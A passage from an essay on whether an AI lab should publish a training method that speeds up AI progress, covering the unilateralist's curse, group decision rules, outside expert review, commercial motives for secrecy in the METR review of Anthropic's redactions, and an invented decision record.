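Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this calls for when true values are centred on zero and vary as widely as the errors do. If two groups hold the finding, each should publish only if it estimates the value of publishing at more than 0.54 standard deviations. With four groups, the threshold is one standard deviation. Suppose one standard deviation is 4 units for the team, which is how much the value of publishing changes when *p* changes by 0.2. The team should then publish only if it estimates the value at more than about 2.2 units if one other group has the method,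 or 4 units if three do. The break-even probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.51 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. If *p* is 0.5, publishing is worth only 2 units, so the team should hold back in both cases.

The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that people often mistake the unilateralist's curse for a collective action problem that affects all agents. People who hold the finding and allow for the curse, as in this calculation, avoid most of the damage.

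But the correction treats other holders' silence as a sign of disapproval. An AI company may keep a cheaper training method secret just to have the savings to itself, so its silence is weak evidence that publication would be harmful. If companies hide most of their methods for profit, too little research may already be published, and extra caution could make that worse.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a related objection, that many historical advances came from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful defiance better than failures. They add that if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse could even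 have done some good by offsetting them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, disagrees with them outright. Commercial secrecy may already discourage publication, so the team should estimate how strong it is before raising its threshold.

### Deciding as a group

Talking to the other holders would be better than guessing their reasons, but the team first has to find out who they are. If it asks rivals whether they also know how to train models much more cheaply, it reveals that this is possible. It can still discuss whether faster AI is good with anyone, without revealing anything about the method. It needs confidentiality only for the details behind *A* and *k*.

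A majority vote requires a list of voters and a promise from each to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should be on the list. Limiting it to people who could publish makes the voters easy to identify, but it excludes millions of others whom publication may affect. Arguably, the list should also exclude any holder who intends to publish whatever the result, since that holder would influence the others without giving up anything. If the team can't hold a vote, it can imagine one and publish only if it expects a majority of holders to agree. An imagined vote works less well if the team overestimates how many people share its opinion, but it should still restrain a team that knows it is unusually optimistic.

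The holders could also let one of them decide. The paper's deliberately silly example is a rule that the tallest person chooses. In the earlier case of five holders, this would cut the chance of a harmful publication from 58% to 16%, because only one person's mistake could cause it. The holders have to know the rule in advance, and a holder who can't tell whether she is the tallest can't follow it.

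A more realistic version is to defer to laws, journals or other institutions. The institution has to cover everyone who has the finding, because if each country makes its own law, the most permissive country may decide for all of them. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed under shared guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They could openly name the research they were pausing, but the team can't describe its method to every laboratory without giving up the secrecy it is trying to protect.

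### Who should review the decision

Whittlestone and Ovadya list further questions for the field, including which process should govern release decisions, who should take part, and who should manage and pay for it. They point out that biology and computer security already have institutions for this, such as the specialist organisations that classify microorganisms by risk. They want AI to have established processes too, partly so that laboratories can't use the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

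The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, researchers and civil society, offers more practical guidance. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker before telling the public, and the maker fixes it. The Partnership observes that AI researchers often have no equivalent person to notify. Realistic fake videos exploit a weakness in human eyesight, which nobody can patch. Researchers working on detection might help, but anyone can claim to be one, and vetting them takes time. Even looking for the right people may reveal that the technology exists.

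The problem is worse when a finding would speed up AI progress. The team could tell a government, a safety institute or its rivals, but none of them can make cheaper training safe. Rivals are also the most likely to use the method. A government could at least prepare for faster progress, though it might also want the method for its own programmes. The team should therefore decide what it wants the recipient to do before choosing whom to tell.

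The Partnership's most useful proposal for this case is a pool of outside experts who would sign non-disclosure agreements and advise on difficult decisions. It suggests including security specialists, social scientists, ethicists, people from affected communities and science fiction writers. The pool would help the team catch mistakes its own staff share, unless the experts all share them too. At least one reviewer should expect faster AI to be bad and another expect it to be good, and each should write down an estimate before hearing the others.

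The Partnership on AI warns that a slow review process may tempt researchers to avoid it, and suggests a quick route for low-risk work. Elaborate reviews could also disadvantage small organisations. If one laboratory delays a release while it prepares safeguards, a competitor may launch something similar without them in the meantime.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

The Partnership lists incentives that can bias review toward either publishing or withholding. These include reputation, profit, the influence a company gains by releasing tools that everyone adopts, and reviewers' temptation to play safe by saying no. It also wants the field to avoid restrictive release policies that are presented as responsible but really protect intellectual property.

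A recent case shows how hard it is for outsiders to recognise such a policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

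According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". The team has the same reason for withholding a paper on training, but Anthropic applied it to evidence about risk.

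Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given a different explanation of why it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety. Some information might help malicious actors, and some was "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Both explanations can be true of the same passage, because anything that helps a rival train better models faster will probably also help it win customers. The two motives therefore usually lead to the same redactions.

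Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) mentioned the redactions alongside the company's target valuation of $1.4 trillion and wrote that the evidence would "supposedly" help competitors. Anthropic did allow METR to publish a worrying conclusion, but that doesn't settle the company's motive, because news that it is improving its models twice as fast may attract investors as well as alarm people who fear acceleration.

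A better test is whether a company publishes information that would not help a rival. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that exceeding a factor of 2 seemed plausible. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. But it is hard to see how admitting this uncertainty would help another company build AI.

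A company's own behaviour is also evidence of its motives. If it withholds a method because faster AI might be harmful, it should hesitate to use that method at full speed itself. Anthropic delayed its next model, which is some evidence that its concern is sincere. But a company that believes it is unusually careful could honestly want to slow everyone else and keep going, and from outside this looks the same as wanting to win.

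### What outside reviewers can add

A reviewer with access can check claims that the public can't. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

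The terms of access also matter. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. For the November work, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the withheld evidence, but they know roughly what is missing. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could openly disagree in part. It thought the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

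Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Chan and Huamani reported that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it access to models and credits for using them. These facts are a good reason to want a second reviewer with different social ties, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

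In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, objected more broadly that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that outsiders can't inspect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if the alternative was no report. He suggested that Congress demand the full version, and noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks in AI research. Outsiders need that kind of evidence to judge how fast AI will advance and whether more speed would be good, so secrecy meant to prevent acceleration can keep their range for *p* wide.

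The team should therefore ask its reviewers to say separately whether publication would speed up rivals, whether it would reduce the company's profits, and whether they would still withhold the method if it had no commercial value. The Partnership on AI recommends asking why, a year from now, the researchers might regret having published, and why they might regret not having published. Asking both guards against bias in either direction, and the team should be able to answer both before it decides.

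### A decision record

The team can fit the result on one page. In this example, the team chooses to wait 50 days, and all the entries are invented:

| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Date and finding | 7 December 2026; cheaper training method, with paper and code |
| *p*, the chance that faster progress is good | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| *A*, the size of the acceleration's effect | 1 to 60 units; best guess 10 |
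| *k*, the value of other effects | −2 to +6 units; best guess 2 |
| Value of publishing now | −2 to +6 units, at the best guesses for *A* and *k* |
| Other likely holders | One to three companies; their silence may be commercial |
| Evidence awaited | Result of talks between leading companies about a pause, due in mid-January |
| *q*, the chance of learning the sign | 0.25 |
| *r*, the chance that a rival publishes first | 0.2 |
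| *c*, the cost of the delay | 0.5 units |
| Rule used | Wait, because *c* is below 4*q*(1 − *r*) = 0.8 |
| Commercial interest | Waiting keeps the company's cost advantage |
| Reviewers | Five named outsiders under non-disclosure agreements; none owns shares; one objects, reasons attached |
| If no evidence arrives | The reviewers vote, and the company accepts the result |
| Review date and person responsible | 26 January 2027; a named manager who is not an author |

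Writing the numbers down makes the weak points easier to find. The case for waiting uses *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.7, learning whether faster progress is good would add only 2.4 units, so the limit on *c* would fall to 0.48 and the team would do slightly better to publish at once. The reviewer who objects may simply estimate *p* at 0.7. The wide range for *A* is another weak point, because the team should probably publish if *A* is 1 unit, while the consequences of a mistake are much larger if it is 60.

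The record should also name any event that would bring the review forward, such as a rival announcing similar savings. Some developers will want to publish as soon as another group gets close to the same finding, which the Partnership on AI calls evented release. If the team has such a rule, it should define "close" in advance, because it may later be tempted to overestimate how close its rivals are.

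One record can't reveal a pattern, so the company should keep a log of them. The Partnership proposes a log of delayed publications so that researchers can show new employers what they have done and get credit for it. The same log lets reviewers look for signs that the procedure is failing:

- Review dates pass without a decision, or the team keeps moving them without lowering *q*.
- The reasons change but the decision stays the same. A team that first waits for a study, then for a new law and then for a rival's next model may have no evidence in mind that would satisfy it.
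- The reasons always favour the author or the company. If commercial interest had no influence and agreed with the stated public reason half the time, the two would match in 12 decisions out of 12 only about once in 4,096 logs.
- The reviewers never disagree with the team, or the company replaces those who do.
- Researchers bypass review by splitting a finding across several harmless-looking papers, or by calling it safety research.
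- Rivals regularly publish first, but the team doesn't raise its estimates of *r*.
- The company withholds passages that would embarrass it but wouldn't help anybody build AI.
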